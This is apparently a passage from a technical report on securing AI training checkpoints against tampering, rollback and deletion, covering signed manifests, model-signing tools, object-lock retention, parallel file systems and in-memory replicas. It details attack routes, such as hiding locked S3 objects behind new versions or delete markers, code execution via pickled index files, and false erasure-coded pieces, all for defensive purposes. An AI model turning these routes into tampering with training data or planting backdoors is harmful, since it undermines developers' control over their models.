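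Under TUF, a client should never accept files older than those it has already seen. A phone can follow this rule because it stores the details of its last update, but a failed training job may restart on new machines that have no such history. The loader therefore has to get the number of the newest record from outside the checkpoint storage. Keeping that number in the same storage wouldn't help, even if it were encrypted. As *Opal* (2026) points out in its design for a personal AI's private memory, the storage provider could restore an old number along with the matching record.

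The signer can keep this information because it needs to remember only the number and digest of each run's last record. Before a run resumes, the loader sends the signer a random value and receives a signed reply containing that value and the newest record's digest. The random value prevents an attacker from replaying an old reply. If the newest record is for checkpoint C and the storage returns only checkpoint A, the job stops.

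The signer should wait until all the shards are safely stored. Otherwise, a crash during the upload could leave the newest record pointing to a checkpoint that nobody can load. The signer should also accept only the next record number in the sequence. If an attacker got it to sign a record numbered one billion, every genuine record after that could look old, which is known in TUF as a fast-forward attack.

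### Going back on purpose

A signer that accepts only the next record must still allow planned returns to an older checkpoint. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, present REBOUND, a system that records each authorised return as a new entry and never rewinds the history. Applied to the example, the records would look like this:

| Record | Type | Checkpoint | Previous record |
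|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save | A, step 1,000 | None |
| 2 | Save | B, step 2,000 | 1 |
| 3 | Save | C, step 3,000 | 2 |
| 4 | Authorised return | B, step 2,000 | 3 |
| 5 | Save | New checkpoint, step 3,000 | 4 |

If a job restarts after record 4, it loads B, because B is the checkpoint listed in the newest record. Record 4 also includes who ordered the return and why. If someone later tries to load the old C, the loader can detect that record 5 has superseded it.

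When engineers find that C is corrupt, they should also bar it from future use. REBOUND does this by adding a permanent mark to the history and having the newest signature cover the whole history. A separate signed list of barred checkpoints would be weaker, because an attacker could replace the list with an older copy that omits C but still has a valid signature.

An insider with permission to order a rollback can still order a harmful one, but can't hide it. Burke and colleagues let users decide who may order which rollbacks. A training team might let its software go back one or two checkpoints automatically and require two people to approve anything older. In tests with software releases, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds, which would be negligible for a training run that saves every half hour.

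After an ordinary crash, the job needs no return record as long as it loads the newest signed checkpoint. But NeMo AutoModel delays publication, so the job could go back to checkpoint B even though C is complete and signed, and a strict loader would treat that as an attack. The engineer would have to make the loader follow the newest record instead of the pointer, or make the signer wait until C is published.

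### Where to keep the key

The example run has 128 training machines with eight writers each. Under any key arrangement, an attacker who controls a machine can get false data signed for that machine's eight shards by altering them before they are hashed. The arrangements differ in what else the attacker can get signed, and in whether the attacker can continue after losing access to the machine.

| Arrangement | What else a compromised machine can get signed | After the attacker loses access |
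|---|---|---|
| One key shared by all machines | Any checkpoint, with any step and time | A stolen key works until loaders reject it |
| A different key on each machine | Nothing, if loaders tie each key to its own shards | The stolen key still works for those shards |
| A key on the coordinator's machine | Everything, if the attacker controls the coordinator | A stolen key works until loaders reject it |
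| A separate signing service | Nothing, if each machine reports only its own digests | Nothing |
| Short-lived identity with a log | Anything the run's identity may sign | Nothing, once the token and certificate expire |

Separate keys on 128 machines limit the damage if one is stolen, but they are awkward to manage because every replacement machine needs a new key that loaders must be configured to accept. Someone still has to sign the complete manifest to prevent files from different checkpoints from being mixed.

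Having a single coordinator sign the manifest is simpler, and PyTorch's coordinator could collect the digests along with the save plans. But if a compromised machine ran code in the coordinator through a pickled message, it could also use the coordinator's signing key. A hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, would prevent the key from being stolen, but it would still sign whatever the compromised coordinator sent it.

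A separate signing service gives the best protection of the five. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that records and signs hashes during training, and suggests giving each project its own key in a hardware security module. For checkpoints, each machine should send its digests directly to the service under its own identity. The service can then assemble the manifest itself, adding the record number, previous digest and time. If the service instead accepts a finished manifest from the coordinator, an attacker who controls the coordinator can get one entirely false checkpoint signed at each save, but can't get another version of an old checkpoint signed.

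TUF forbids using automated keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. A checkpoint signer can't follow that rule, because a save every half hour means 48 signatures a day, too many for people to make by hand with an offline key. A workable compromise is to keep a root key offline and use it to authorise the signing service's key for one run and a limited time. For the final checkpoint, several people could sign with offline keys.

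Liu and Sharma limit the damage from a stolen key in another way. The system signs one record with each key, hashes that key to derive the next one, and then retires the old key. A thief who takes the key for C can't work backwards to forge A or B, but can derive every later key and forge the records after C.

### Short-lived identities and logs

Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, avoids long-lived keys. The training job obtains a token that proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority then issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The signature and certificate go into an append-only log.

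An attacker who can request the run's token can sign false checkpoints for as long as that access lasts. The log records those signatures, but someone has to check it to notice them. With a save every half hour, the log should gain 48 entries a day, and a 49th would be a reason to investigate. The log doesn't stop a rollback by itself, because A's entry remains valid after C's appears. To prevent one, the loader would have to look up the run's newest entry.

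A public log would show outsiders when the run saves checkpoints and which identity signs them, though not the weights, so many companies would probably prefer a private log. Sigstore's signing library supports private logs, and Sigstore describes Rekor v2, its redesigned log, as cheaper to run. Whoever operates a private log might be able to rewrite it, so a different team should regularly record a digest of its contents.

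### Checking what a machine reported

Recomputing some training steps can catch false data that a signer has accepted. Liu and Sharma's system recomputes randomly chosen steps. At their example rate of 1 percent, it misses a single false step at least 99 percent of the time, so the method is better at catching long-running manipulation than one careful edit.

*SciCheck* (2026) also recomputes random stretches of training, but first records a Merkle root of the checkpoints on a ledger. It picks the stretches using randomness generated only after the root is recorded, so the trainer can't prepare only the stretches that a verifier will check. The verifier has to allow some tolerance because honest runs differ slightly in rounding, and this tolerance could hide very small changes.

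### The OpenSSF model-signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, launched version 1.0 of its model-signing library on 4 April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented the signature format as a standard that June. Signing a model works as follows:

1. The library hashes each file in the model's directory, or pieces of each file.
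2. It lists the paths and digests in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software.
3. It signs the statement with a private key, a certificate, a hardware device or a Sigstore identity.
4. It stores the statement, the signature and the material needed to verify them in a small separate file, leaving the model unchanged.

The signature covers the whole list, which prevents anyone from mixing shards from B and C. But the format has no standard fields for the run, record number or previous checkpoint. Maruseac and colleagues describe custom annotations as a future feature. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for an October release still marked as alpha software, also leaves support for extra information for later.

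It isn't settled where such fields should go. CoSAI suggests extending the signed statement with new properties. In the GitHub proposal *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues for keeping information out of the statement if separate signed claims can represent it better. That would let people add claims later without invalidating the original signature. With this approach, a checkpoint loader would have to require both signatures and confirm that they refer to the same manifest.

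A simpler solution, which works with the current format, is for the signer to write the run identity, step and other fields to a small file in the checkpoint directory before signing. The library then hashes this file with the others, so the signature covers it. After verification, the loader has to read the file and compare its fields with the expected values, because the library doesn't interpret them.

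### Tools for finished models and half-hourly saves

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. For a checkpoint, that means signing a manifest of digests computed at capture. The library's standard command instead hashes the files it finds in a directory. This could also be slow, since one machine reading at 10 GB/s would need almost 11 minutes to hash the 6.48 TB checkpoint, more than a third of a half-hour interval.

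The library's programming interface separates hashing from signing, so with some custom code an engineer could probably give it a manifest built from the writers' digests and avoid reading the whole checkpoint again. Spoczynski and Melara criticise current signing systems for having to measure the whole model again after a small change to the weights. This matters little for pretraining, but it is wasteful when fine-tuning changes only a few weights.

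The signer's identity can also be an obstacle. For automated signing, Sigstore lists four supported platforms: GitHub Actions, GitLab CI, Google Cloud and Buildkite. A training run on Google Cloud could sign with its service account, but a run on a company's own cluster would probably need a private Sigstore installation that accepts the company's login system.

The tools also need testing before a run relies on them. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in which the command-line tool reported success when verification had failed. An automatic resume that depended on the tool's exit code would have loaded an altered checkpoint. Trying to verify a deliberately damaged checkpoint would have exposed the bug.

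CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for model signing. The first is a signature on a single model, the second links the signatures of related models, and the third adds detailed claims and automatic policy checks. The OpenSSF library provides the first level, but detecting rollbacks during a training run requires the second, as well as a trusted record of the newest checkpoint.

The biggest mismatch is that the tools are designed for a trusted training cluster. In its April 2025 announcement, Google recommended signing models during training and verifying them before every use, including as input to another training run. It said this would let users trust the model, provided the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Someone protecting a checkpoint has to plan for a compromised training machine, so the library is better used as a signature format inside a separate signing service than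 as a complete solution.

Public examples of signing involve finished models. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue as part of publishing. A search found no statements by AI laboratories that they sign intermediate checkpoints, although some may do so without announcing it.

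## Locking the stored copies in object stores and file systems

A digest or signature can show that a stored checkpoint has changed, but restoring the original requires at least one good copy that the attacker can't overwrite or delete. Permissions limit who can make changes, and write-once storage blocks changes even by people who have permission. The large cloud providers all offer strong write-once settings. These settings protect the stored data, but a training job that looks up a checkpoint by name may still get different data.

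### Separate identities for separate jobs

A run needs several kinds of access to its checkpoint storage, and no single account needs all of them.

| Identity | What it has to do | What it should be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writer on a training machine | Create new objects | Replace or delete objects, change retention |
| Loader at a resume | Read exact versions | Write anything |
| Clean-up job | Delete checkpoints whose retention has ended | Create objects, shorten retention |
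| Storage administrator | Change policies, retention and clean-up rules | Do so without a second person's approval |

Storage providers differ in whether permission to create objects includes permission to replace them. In Amazon S3, permission to upload an object includes permission to upload another one under the same name. In Google Cloud Storage, replacing an object also requires permission to delete, so an account that can only create objects can't overwrite any. An Azure access token can include permission to create objects without permission to overwrite them.

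In practice, the roles are often combined. KempnerForge deletes old checkpoints itself, so the training job needs permission to delete. Moving deletion to a separate job helps, but then the clean-up rules need protection too. A bucket's lifecycle rules make S3 delete objects after a set time, so someone who can edit those rules can shorten that time to one day and have S3 delete the checkpoints, even without permission to delete objects directly.

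Broad default roles are another cause. Google Cloud can give virtual machines a default account with the Editor role, which covers most resources in a project. Azure's general Contributor role lets its holders read a storage account's keys, and a key gives full access to the data. A ready-made AWS policy for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, lets a job read, write and delete objects in any bucket with "sagemaker" in its name.

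Some teams mount a bucket as an ordinary directory. The mounting software normally uses one set of credentials for all local users, so the storage system can't distinguish between them.

A replication job has to read the main copy and write the backup, but if it can also delete them, an attacker who takes over the job can destroy both. A backup in a separate cloud account with its own administrators is safer. S3 can replicate a locked bucket to another account or region as immutable copies, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enabling S3 Object Lock on existing buckets* (2023).

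### Retention in Amazon S3

With versioning switched on, S3 keeps the old contents of an object when someone uploads new contents under the same name. Object Lock, S3's write-once feature, requires versioning and protects individual versions. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes:

- In governance mode, users with a special bypass permission can delete a locked version early or change its retention.
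- In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten its retention period, not even the account's root user. The only way around the lock is to delete the whole AWS account.

Governance mode stops the training job and most users from deleting locked checkpoints, but it doesn't stop a storage administrator with the bypass permission or anyone who has stolen that administrator's credentials. They may not even have to request the bypass themselves, because AWS's web console adds the instruction to its requests by default. Compliance mode is the better choice for a run whose checkpoints must be protected from its own administrators.

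Someone who types seven years instead of seven days in compliance mode will pay for seven years of storage, so AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first. A bucket policy can also set a minimum and a maximum retention period. An object's own settings override the bucket's default, so without a minimum, a compromised writer with permission to set retention could upload shards that unlock almost immediately.

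A legal hold locks a version with no end date, but anyone with permission to place holds can also remove them. Variable retention, a newer option, is harder to undo. If an engineer places an event hold with a duration of seven days, for example, the version stays locked until seven days after someone releases the hold. An attacker who releases it still has to wait a week before deleting the version, which gives the team time to notice. An event hold suits the last checkpoint before a risky change to the run, when nobody knows how long the checkpoint will be needed.

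According to AWS, once Object Lock is on for a bucket, nobody can turn it off or suspend versioning. But if the team encrypts its checkpoints with a key in AWS's key service, an attacker could make the locked copies unreadable by deleting the key. The service waits at least seven days before it deletes a key, so a scheduled key deletion should set off an alarm.

### Retention in Google Cloud Storage and Azure

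In Google Cloud Storage, a retention policy on a bucket prevents users from deleting or replacing an object until it reaches a set age. An administrator can shorten the retention period or remove the policy until someone locks it. Locking is permanent, and afterwards an administrator can only lengthen the period. Google also offers retention settings for individual objects, which users with a special permission can remove unless the settings are locked.

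Azure applies time-based retention either to a whole container, its equivalent of a bucket, or to individual object versions. An administrator can delete an unlocked policy, so it is suitable only for testing. Once the policy is locked, an administrator can extend it but not remove it.

| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that some users can lift | Governance mode | Unlocked policy or object retention | Unlocked policy |
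| Setting that nobody can lift early | Compliance mode | Locked policy or object retention | Locked policy |
| New upload under a locked object's name | Succeeds as a new version | Fails if versioning is off | Fails with a container policy, succeeds as a new version with a version policy |
| Identifier of the exact copy | Version ID | Generation number | Version ID |
| Condition that refuses an existing name | If-None-Match: * | Generation must equal 0 | If-None-Match: * |

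### A newer version can hide a locked one

AWS says that retention doesn't prevent new versions of a locked S3 object, but an engineer who has read only that locked objects can't be overwritten could easily miss this. Suppose a writer uploads a shard to S3 and locks it for seven days, and an attacker with upload permission then uploads an altered shard under the same name. S3 accepts it as a new version. The original remains intact and locked, but a loader that asks for the shard by name receives the altered one.

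Deletion works similarly. An ordinary delete request for a locked object succeeds, but S3 only puts a delete marker on top of the locked version. The next job that requests the shard by name gets an error that it doesn't exist. AWS notes that lifecycle rules can also place delete markers on locked objects. A training library that deletes old checkpoints would therefore appear to have freed the space, but the company would still be paying to store the hidden versions.

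If the bucket locks every upload by default, the attacker's version is locked too. In compliance mode, nobody can remove it for seven days. That preserves the evidence, but the team can't restore the old version by deleting the newer one.

A resuming job therefore has to request the exact version. S3 returns a version ID when an upload finishes, so the writer can report this ID to the signing service along with the shard's digest, and the manifest can list both. A loader that requests that ID gets the original even if newer versions or delete markers exist. It still has to check the digest, because the version ID only identifies the upload, and the data may have changed before it was uploaded.

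PyTorch's index lists file names without version IDs, so the standard loader cannot request a particular version. One solution is a small program that downloads the versions listed in the signed manifest to an empty directory, and the job loads from there. The pointer to the latest checkpoint needs separate protection because it must change after every save.

### Refusing to replace an existing name

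A conditional write prevents the newer version from being created. The writer adds the header `If-None-Match: *` to its upload request, and S3 rejects the upload if the name is already in use. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* explains that for a multipart upload, S3 applies this check only when the writer asks it to assemble the parts.

An attacker who stores another object under a shard's name while the shard is uploading can make the genuine upload fail at the last step. Software that names shards by their digests may take this error to mean that an identical shard is already in storage, and carry on. It should hash the existing object first.

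An attacker won't add the header voluntarily, so the bucket has to require it. AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* gives sample policies. The first one allows uploads that include the header, but AWS adds permissions from different policies together, so a broader permission elsewhere would still let the same user upload without it. An explicit denial takes precedence over every permission. This statement, adapted from the second sample, denies any upload without the header:

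```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:PutObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::run-checkpoints/*",
  "Condition": {
    "Null": { "s3:if-none-match": "true" },
    "Bool": { "s3:ObjectCreationOperation": "true" }
  }
}
```

The last condition exempts the requests that start a multipart upload and send its parts, because those requests can't include the header. Anyone who can edit the bucket policy can remove the statement, so the policy is weaker than a compliance lock.

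Attackers who can delete objects can also bypass conditional writes. S3 checks only the current version of an object, and if that version is a delete marker, it allows the write. An attacker can therefore send an ordinary delete request and then upload an altered shard with the required header. Conditional writes work only if the writers have no permission to delete.

AWS's page of sample policies says that copy requests with these headers fail, but AWS's *Amazon S3 adds conditional write functionality to copy operations* (2025) announced support for them in October 2025. The page is probably out of date, and a test copy would show whether these requests work.

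S3 also supports conditional deletes, which succeed only if the object still has the ETag the caller specifies. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025) presents them as protection against accidents when several programs write to the same bucket. They would stop a clean-up job from deleting an object that changed after the job listed it. An attacker who can read the object can look up its current ETag and meet the condition.

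Support for conditional writes and locking varies among other object stores that imitate S3. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, extended conditional writes to ordinary uploads, multipart uploads and copies in 2026. The storage company VAST Data doesn't support conditional writes in buckets with versioning, and its locking feature switches versioning on, so a team using VAST has to choose between conditional writes and locking. Locking is the better choice if the loader requests exact versions, because conditional writes don't prevent deletion.

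### Fast storage that cannot lock

S3 Express One Zone is Amazon's low-latency storage class, and AWS recommends it for training data that a run needs often and quickly. It uses a different kind of bucket, called a directory bucket. These buckets don't support Object Lock, versioning or replication (AWS, *Differences for directory buckets*), so an overwritten shard can't be recovered from the bucket.

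Directory buckets also lack S3's event notifications and server access logs, which a team might otherwise use to detect an overwrite. Access uses temporary session credentials that apply to a whole bucket, according to AWS's *High performance workloads*. Unless the team sets narrower limits, a training machine that needs to write eight shards may be able to replace all 1,024. Giving each run its own bucket at least keeps a compromised run away from the other runs' checkpoints.

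A team can still save to the fast directory bucket first and then copy the checkpoint to an ordinary bucket with Object Lock. S3 doesn't replicate directory buckets, so the team has to run the copying itself. The copying program should check each shard's digest as it copies, because otherwise it might lock an altered shard as the protected copy.

Support for S3's interface doesn't guarantee support for its locks. Dell's OneFS file system accepts S3 requests but supports neither versioning nor Object Lock through them, and Dell recommends its own SmartLock feature instead. VAST Data's *S3 Object Locking Overview* states that a bucket can have locking only if it isn't also shared over NFS or SMB. Azure has had a similar restriction for accounts with NFS access. These restrictions probably exist because file-sharing protocols let programs edit files in place, which a lock would have to forbid.

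Before relying on a lock, an engineer can test it by locking a disposable object for a day and trying to delete that exact version with the most powerful credentials available.

### Parallel file systems

Parallel file systems such as Lustre were designed for clusters in which every machine is trusted. By default, a Lustre server accepts whatever user ID the training machine sends with a request. An attacker with root access to one machine can therefore pose as any user.

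Many sites switch on root squash, which makes the server treat root as an ordinary user with few permissions. This prevents administrators' mistakes more than attacks, because an attacker with root on the training machine can switch to the account that owns the checkpoints and overwrite them. Lustre can also authenticate users through Kerberos, a login system based on temporary tickets, and can confine a group of machines to one directory. Confinement is particularly useful for checkpoints because it stops a compromised machine in one project from reaching another project's files. Neither measure protects a run from its own machines, which need write access to save checkpoints.

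Anyone who can write to a directory can usually replace a read-only shard in it with an altered one, because deleting or renaming a file requires write permission for the directory, not for the file. Linux has an immutable flag that blocks this, but root can remove it with a single command.

A snapshot is a read-only image of the whole file system at one moment, so deleted files can be recovered from it. Storage server administrators can delete snapshots, though. Like content addressing, snapshots save little space with checkpoints.

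A safer design uses the file system only for speed. A separate machine mounts it read-only, checks each new shard against the manifest and copies it to a locked bucket, using credentials that no training machine has. Copying every 6.48 TB checkpoint within a 30-minute save interval requires a sustained 3.6 GB/s, while copying only every tenth checkpoint requires 0.36 GB/s.

AWS's managed version of Lustre can automatically export changes to a linked S3 bucket. If the export includes deletions, deleting a directory on the file system also deletes the copies in the bucket. If the bucket has Object Lock, the old versions survive under delete markers.

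### The Beijing deletion case

In September 2024, an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang deleted about 89 TB of his employer's data in Beijing. The fullest account is 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026). It is a reprint from the newspaper of China's prosecution service, so it mostly gives the prosecution's view.

Wang worked on AI-generated short dramas. That summer, his department moved its data to a new cluster and told staff three times in a group chat that they no longer had the right to use the old one. He confirmed that he had read this, but nobody had disabled his login. On 3 September, he logged in to the old cluster, couldn't find his own department's folder and opened one belonging to the AI games department. He then used full administrator rights to run a command that deleted everything in that folder without asking for confirmation.

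The command ran for more than 17 hours before the operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. The folder held several models that generate and render 3D objects, along with their training data. The games department stopped all development and spent nearly 20 days recovering most of the files.

Wang said he had thought the data were abandoned. Prosecutors found chat messages showing that he had used company GPUs to train models for someone outside the company, and argued that he wanted to free up space for this work. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan in damages. 法治日报's *程序员用代码删公司89TB数据获刑AI算法工程师为干私活删公司89TB数据* (2026) also reports that a higher court rejected his appeal on 26 June.

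Disabling the old accounts would have been the simplest protection. An alarm would have helped too. If the deletion ran at a steady speed, it removed about 5 TB an hour, so stopping it after one hour would have saved about 84 of the 89 TB.

In an S3 bucket with a compliance lock, Wang's administrator rights would not have let him destroy the data while the lock lasted. His command would have failed or added delete markers, which the staff could have removed without recovering any files. But some of the models and training data were probably months old, so a seven-day lock on them would have expired long before September. If a company needs files for a whole project, the retention period has to last as long as the project.

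### Copies made by automatic replication

Storage systems often make extra copies for speed, and someone could alter a checkpoint in any of them. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance makes such copies for training runs on thousands of GPUs. The company stores its checkpoints in HDFS, a file system that normally keeps three copies of every file on different servers.

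ByteDance tests its models during training, often in a different data centre. Fetching one large model's checkpoint over the long-distance link used to take about two hours. Now the storage system starts copying the checkpoint's shards as soon as the training run begins to save them, and a name service directs the test jobs to the local copies. This cut the average time to fetch and merge a checkpoint by 76.1 percent.

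Over 30 days, the 3,589 tests found 156 cases in which a model had become worse. The test results can trigger a rollback of the training run, so an attacker who altered only the remote copies could provoke an unnecessary rollback or hide a real problem without touching the copy that the run would load. The test jobs should check the shards against the same signed manifest that a resume uses, and must do so before merging the shards because the merged files have different digests.

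The other mechanism speeds up restarts. When thousands of processes start at once, many of them read the same few files, such as the checkpoint's index and the files with shared parameters, and overload the servers that hold them. ByteDance's training software identifies these files to the storage system in advance. The system then raises the number of copies from three to 64 for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, or to 128 for 20,000, and deletes the extra copies after the start. In a test with 2,048 GPUs and 128 copies, loading took 22.78 seconds instead of 38.48.

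One of these files is .metadata, the index that PyTorch 2.7 reads with the unrestricted pickle function. Suppose an attacker who controls one storage server alters its copy of the index. If 20,000 processes share 128 copies evenly, about 156 of them will read the altered copy and could run the attacker's code. A single machine checking the index would most likely read a genuine copy and find nothing wrong. Either every process has to verify the bytes it receives, or one machine has to verify them and send those same bytes to the others. HDFS keeps its checksums on the same server as the data, so an attacker who controls that server can replace both.

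Replication is no substitute for retention, because deleting a file in HDFS removes all of its copies, whether there are three or 128. Extra copies can also remain after engineers bar a corrupt checkpoint from future use, so the engineers have to make sure that the name service no longer directs anyone to a copy in another data centre.

### What retention costs

Saving the 6.48 TB example checkpoint every 30 minutes produces 48 checkpoints a day. Locking each one for seven days means storing 336 at a time, or about 2.2 PB. The table compares this schedule with others, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month. The last column shows how much training a run could lose if an attacker destroyed every unlocked copy.

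| What the run locks | Checkpoints stored | Storage | Cost per month | Most work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint for 7 days | 336 | 2.2 PB | $43,500 | 30 minutes |
| Every tenth checkpoint for 7 days | 34 | 220 TB | $4,400 | 5 hours |
| Every checkpoint for 1 day, every tenth for 7 days | 77 | 500 TB | $10,000 | 30 minutes |
| Every tenth checkpoint for 70 days | 336 | 2.2 PB | $43,500 | 5 hours |

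Even the most expensive schedule adds only about 3 percent to the cost of the GPUs, which is about $1.5 million a month for 1,024 GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each. A second locked copy in another account would double the storage bill.

Locking every checkpoint for a week is still hard to justify on saved training time alone. It costs about $39,000 a month more than locking every tenth checkpoint, and saves at most four and a half hours of training per attack, worth about $9,200. An attacker would have to destroy the unlocked copies more than four times a month for the savings to cover the extra storage cost.

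How long checkpoints stay locked may matter more than how many are locked. Deleted files are usually discovered at the next resume, but a planted backdoor can stay hidden for weeks. If locks last seven days, the locks on every checkpoint from before the change may have expired by then, and the clean-up job may have deleted those checkpoints. A team can lock every tenth checkpoint for 70 days with the same amount of storage as locking every checkpoint for seven.

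The mixed schedule in the third row is a good starting point. In compliance mode, S3 lets a user extend a lock but not shorten it, so the run can lock every upload for one day and a separate service can later extend the lock on every tenth checkpoint. The team could extend a few of these locks to the end of the run, at about $130 a month for each checkpoint.

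## Protecting copies held in other machines' memory

A peer-memory replica is a copy of one training machine's shards that another machine keeps in its own memory. Write-once storage can't protect these replicas because the run overwrites them every few minutes or even at every step, with no storage system in between to block changes. A restarting job also reads them before any stored checkpoint, so it can load false data even when every locked checkpoint is intact. Protecting them requires digests that the machine holding the copy can't alter, with a signed checkpoint in storage as a fallback.

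### Why runs keep copies in memory

If saving a checkpoint takes s minutes, loading it takes l minutes and the run saves every T minutes, a failure wastes s + T/2 + l minutes on average. *Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MT-NLG, a large language model whose state takes 42 minutes to save or load over a 20 Gbit/s storage link. Even if the run saves continuously, a failure wastes 42 + 21 + 42 = 105 minutes on average.

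Gemini (unrelated to Google's models of that name) saves checkpoints to the host memory of the training machines instead. The machines in the main tests had plenty of room for them, with 1,152 GB of host memory and 320 GB of GPU memory. The network between the machines ran at 400 Gbit/s per machine, while the shared storage provided 20 Gbit/s in total.

When Gemini keeps two copies of each machine's state, it divides the machines into pairs. Each machine keeps its own state in host memory and sends a copy to its partner. If two machines fail at once, the run loses data only if they are partners. The probability of that is 1/(N − 1) for N machines, or 6.7 percent for 16 machines and 0.8 percent for the 128 machines in the 405-billion-parameter example. Arranging the machines in a ring, with each sending its copy to the next, would double the risk. These figures assume that any two machines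 are equally likely to fail together, which isn't true if partners share a power supply.

The copies use the same network as the training traffic. Gemini measures when the network is idle during the first 20 or so steps, then sends checkpoints in small pieces during the idle periods of later steps. Each piece arrives in a small buffer in the partner machine's GPU memory, and the partner moves it to host memory while the next one arrives. In a test with a 40-billion-parameter model, sending the whole checkpoint at the start of a step made steps 10.1 percent longer, while Gemini's schedule added almost no time.

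Each machine in the example run writes eight of the 1,024 shards. With Gemini, it would also hold its partner's eight, so without digests, an attacker who controls one machine could falsify 16 shards instead of eight.

### How long a recovery takes

Gemini looks for a copy in the machine's own memory, then in its partner's, then in storage. After a software crash, every machine reloads its own copy, and no checkpoint data cross the network. After a hardware failure, the replacement machine fetches its state from the partner, and the others reload their own copies. If both partners in a pair suffer hardware failures, all machines must load the last checkpoint in storage, because the copies still in memory are from a later step.

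With a 100-billion-parameter model on 16 machines, fetching the state from a partner took less than three seconds, but the whole recovery took much longer:

| Part of the recovery | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | 15 s |
| Turning the copies in memory into files | 162 s |
| Restarting and warming up the training software | 253 s |
| Getting a replacement machine, after a hardware failure | 4 to 7 min |

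Recovery took about 7 minutes in total after a software failure and 12 minutes after a hardware failure. Hashing an example shard takes about three seconds, and all 1,024 processes can hash their shards in parallel, so checking every copy would lengthen either recovery by less than 1 percent.

### Erasure coding and false pieces

Qi, Li and colleagues, in *ECCHECK*, replace Gemini's plain copies with erasure coding, which stores combinations of the data so that a run can survive more failures with the same amount of memory. In their example, four machines have to protect four blocks of state, d0 to d3:

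| Machine | What it stores |
|---|---|
| 0 | d0 and d1 |
| 1 | d2 and d3 |
| 2 | d0 + d2 and d1 + d3 |
| 3 | d0 − d2 and d1 − d3 |

Any two of these machines hold enough data to reconstruct all four blocks. Gemini's pairs use the same amount of memory but lose data in two of the six possible two-machine failures. ECCheck saved checkpoints up to 5.2 times faster than remote storage and recovered up to 13.9 times faster.

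Erasure coding can rebuild missing blocks, but an error in a surviving block can spread to the rebuilt ones. Suppose machines 0 and 1 fail, and machine 2 returns d0 + d2 + e instead of d0 + d2. The other stored value is d0 − d2. Recovery computes d0 as half the sum of the two values and d2 as half their difference, so both blocks are wrong by e/2. ECCheck uses XOR-based arithmetic instead, but an error can spread in the same way.

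Spare pieces help only up to a point. If the code adds m pieces to the minimum it needs, it can replace m missing ones. Finding false ones is harder, because the software doesn't know which they are, and it works reliably only if

missing pieces + 2 × false pieces ≤ m.

In the example, m is 2, but the left side is 3 if one machine has failed and another supplies false data. The pieces from the three remaining machines are then inconsistent, but there is no way to tell from the pieces alone which one is false. If two machines have failed, a false piece doesn't even cause an inconsistency.

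With trustworthy digests, the software can discard a false piece and treat it as missing, so the condition becomes missing + false ≤ m. The digests should be those of the original blocks, because a compromised machine that computes a false combination could also report a matching digest for it. In the example, after one machine fails, the software can try the three pairs of surviving machines and keep the result that matches the original digests. Qi and colleagues leave security out of their study, so an engineer would have to add this check.

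### Recomputing the state on separate machines

Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Checkmate*, take a different approach, in which the GPUs don't copy their state at all. In ordinary data-parallel training, the machines exchange gradients at every step and then all apply the same update. Checkmate's network switch sends an extra copy of the final gradients to a few separate machines without GPUs, called shadow nodes. These start with the same weights and optimizer state and apply the same update:

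new state = update(old state, gradients)

The shadow nodes have a current checkpoint after every step. One server with 28 processor cores kept up with a 6.7-billion-parameter model. For a run with about 16,000 GPUs, the extra connections would add less than 0.8 percent to the network equipment.

Shadow nodes are useful to a defender because they compute the same state a second time. If someone edits the weights or optimizer state on a training machine, or a faulty GPU miscalculates an update, the shadow copy won't contain the edit or error. False gradients would still corrupt the shadow copy, because the shadow nodes apply them too.

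Comparing digests of the two states works only if the arithmetic matches bit for bit. GPUs and CPUs can round differently, for instance if one combines a multiplication and an addition into a single operation. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained an image-recognition model, compared the training and shadow states to the eighth decimal place after each step, and found no differences.

That is good evidence that recovery works, but the comparison is too coarse to catch tampering. For a 32-bit weight near 0.001, dozens of distinct values agree to eight decimal places. The problem is worse for the second moment, which averages squared gradients. If a weight's gradients are around 0.00001, its second moment is around 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing it by 100 would not change the first eight decimals. A security check needs to compare exact bits or use a tolerance relative to the size of each value.

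Checkmate doesn't yet support runs that divide the weights and optimizer state among the machines, as many of the largest runs do. In such runs, the machines exchange updated weights after each step. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest copying those weights to the shadow nodes and inferring the gradients from them, but leave this for future work. Copying the weights would also weaken the security benefit, because a shadow node would then accept weights from a training machine instead of computing them itself.

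### What the products do

Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, a service for running training clusters, has offered in-memory checkpoints to all customers since September 2025 (AWS, *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, 2025). A background program manages the memory and copies each checkpoint to adjacent machines, according to AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing*. The sample code in AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* saves to memory every 10 steps and to S3 every 50.

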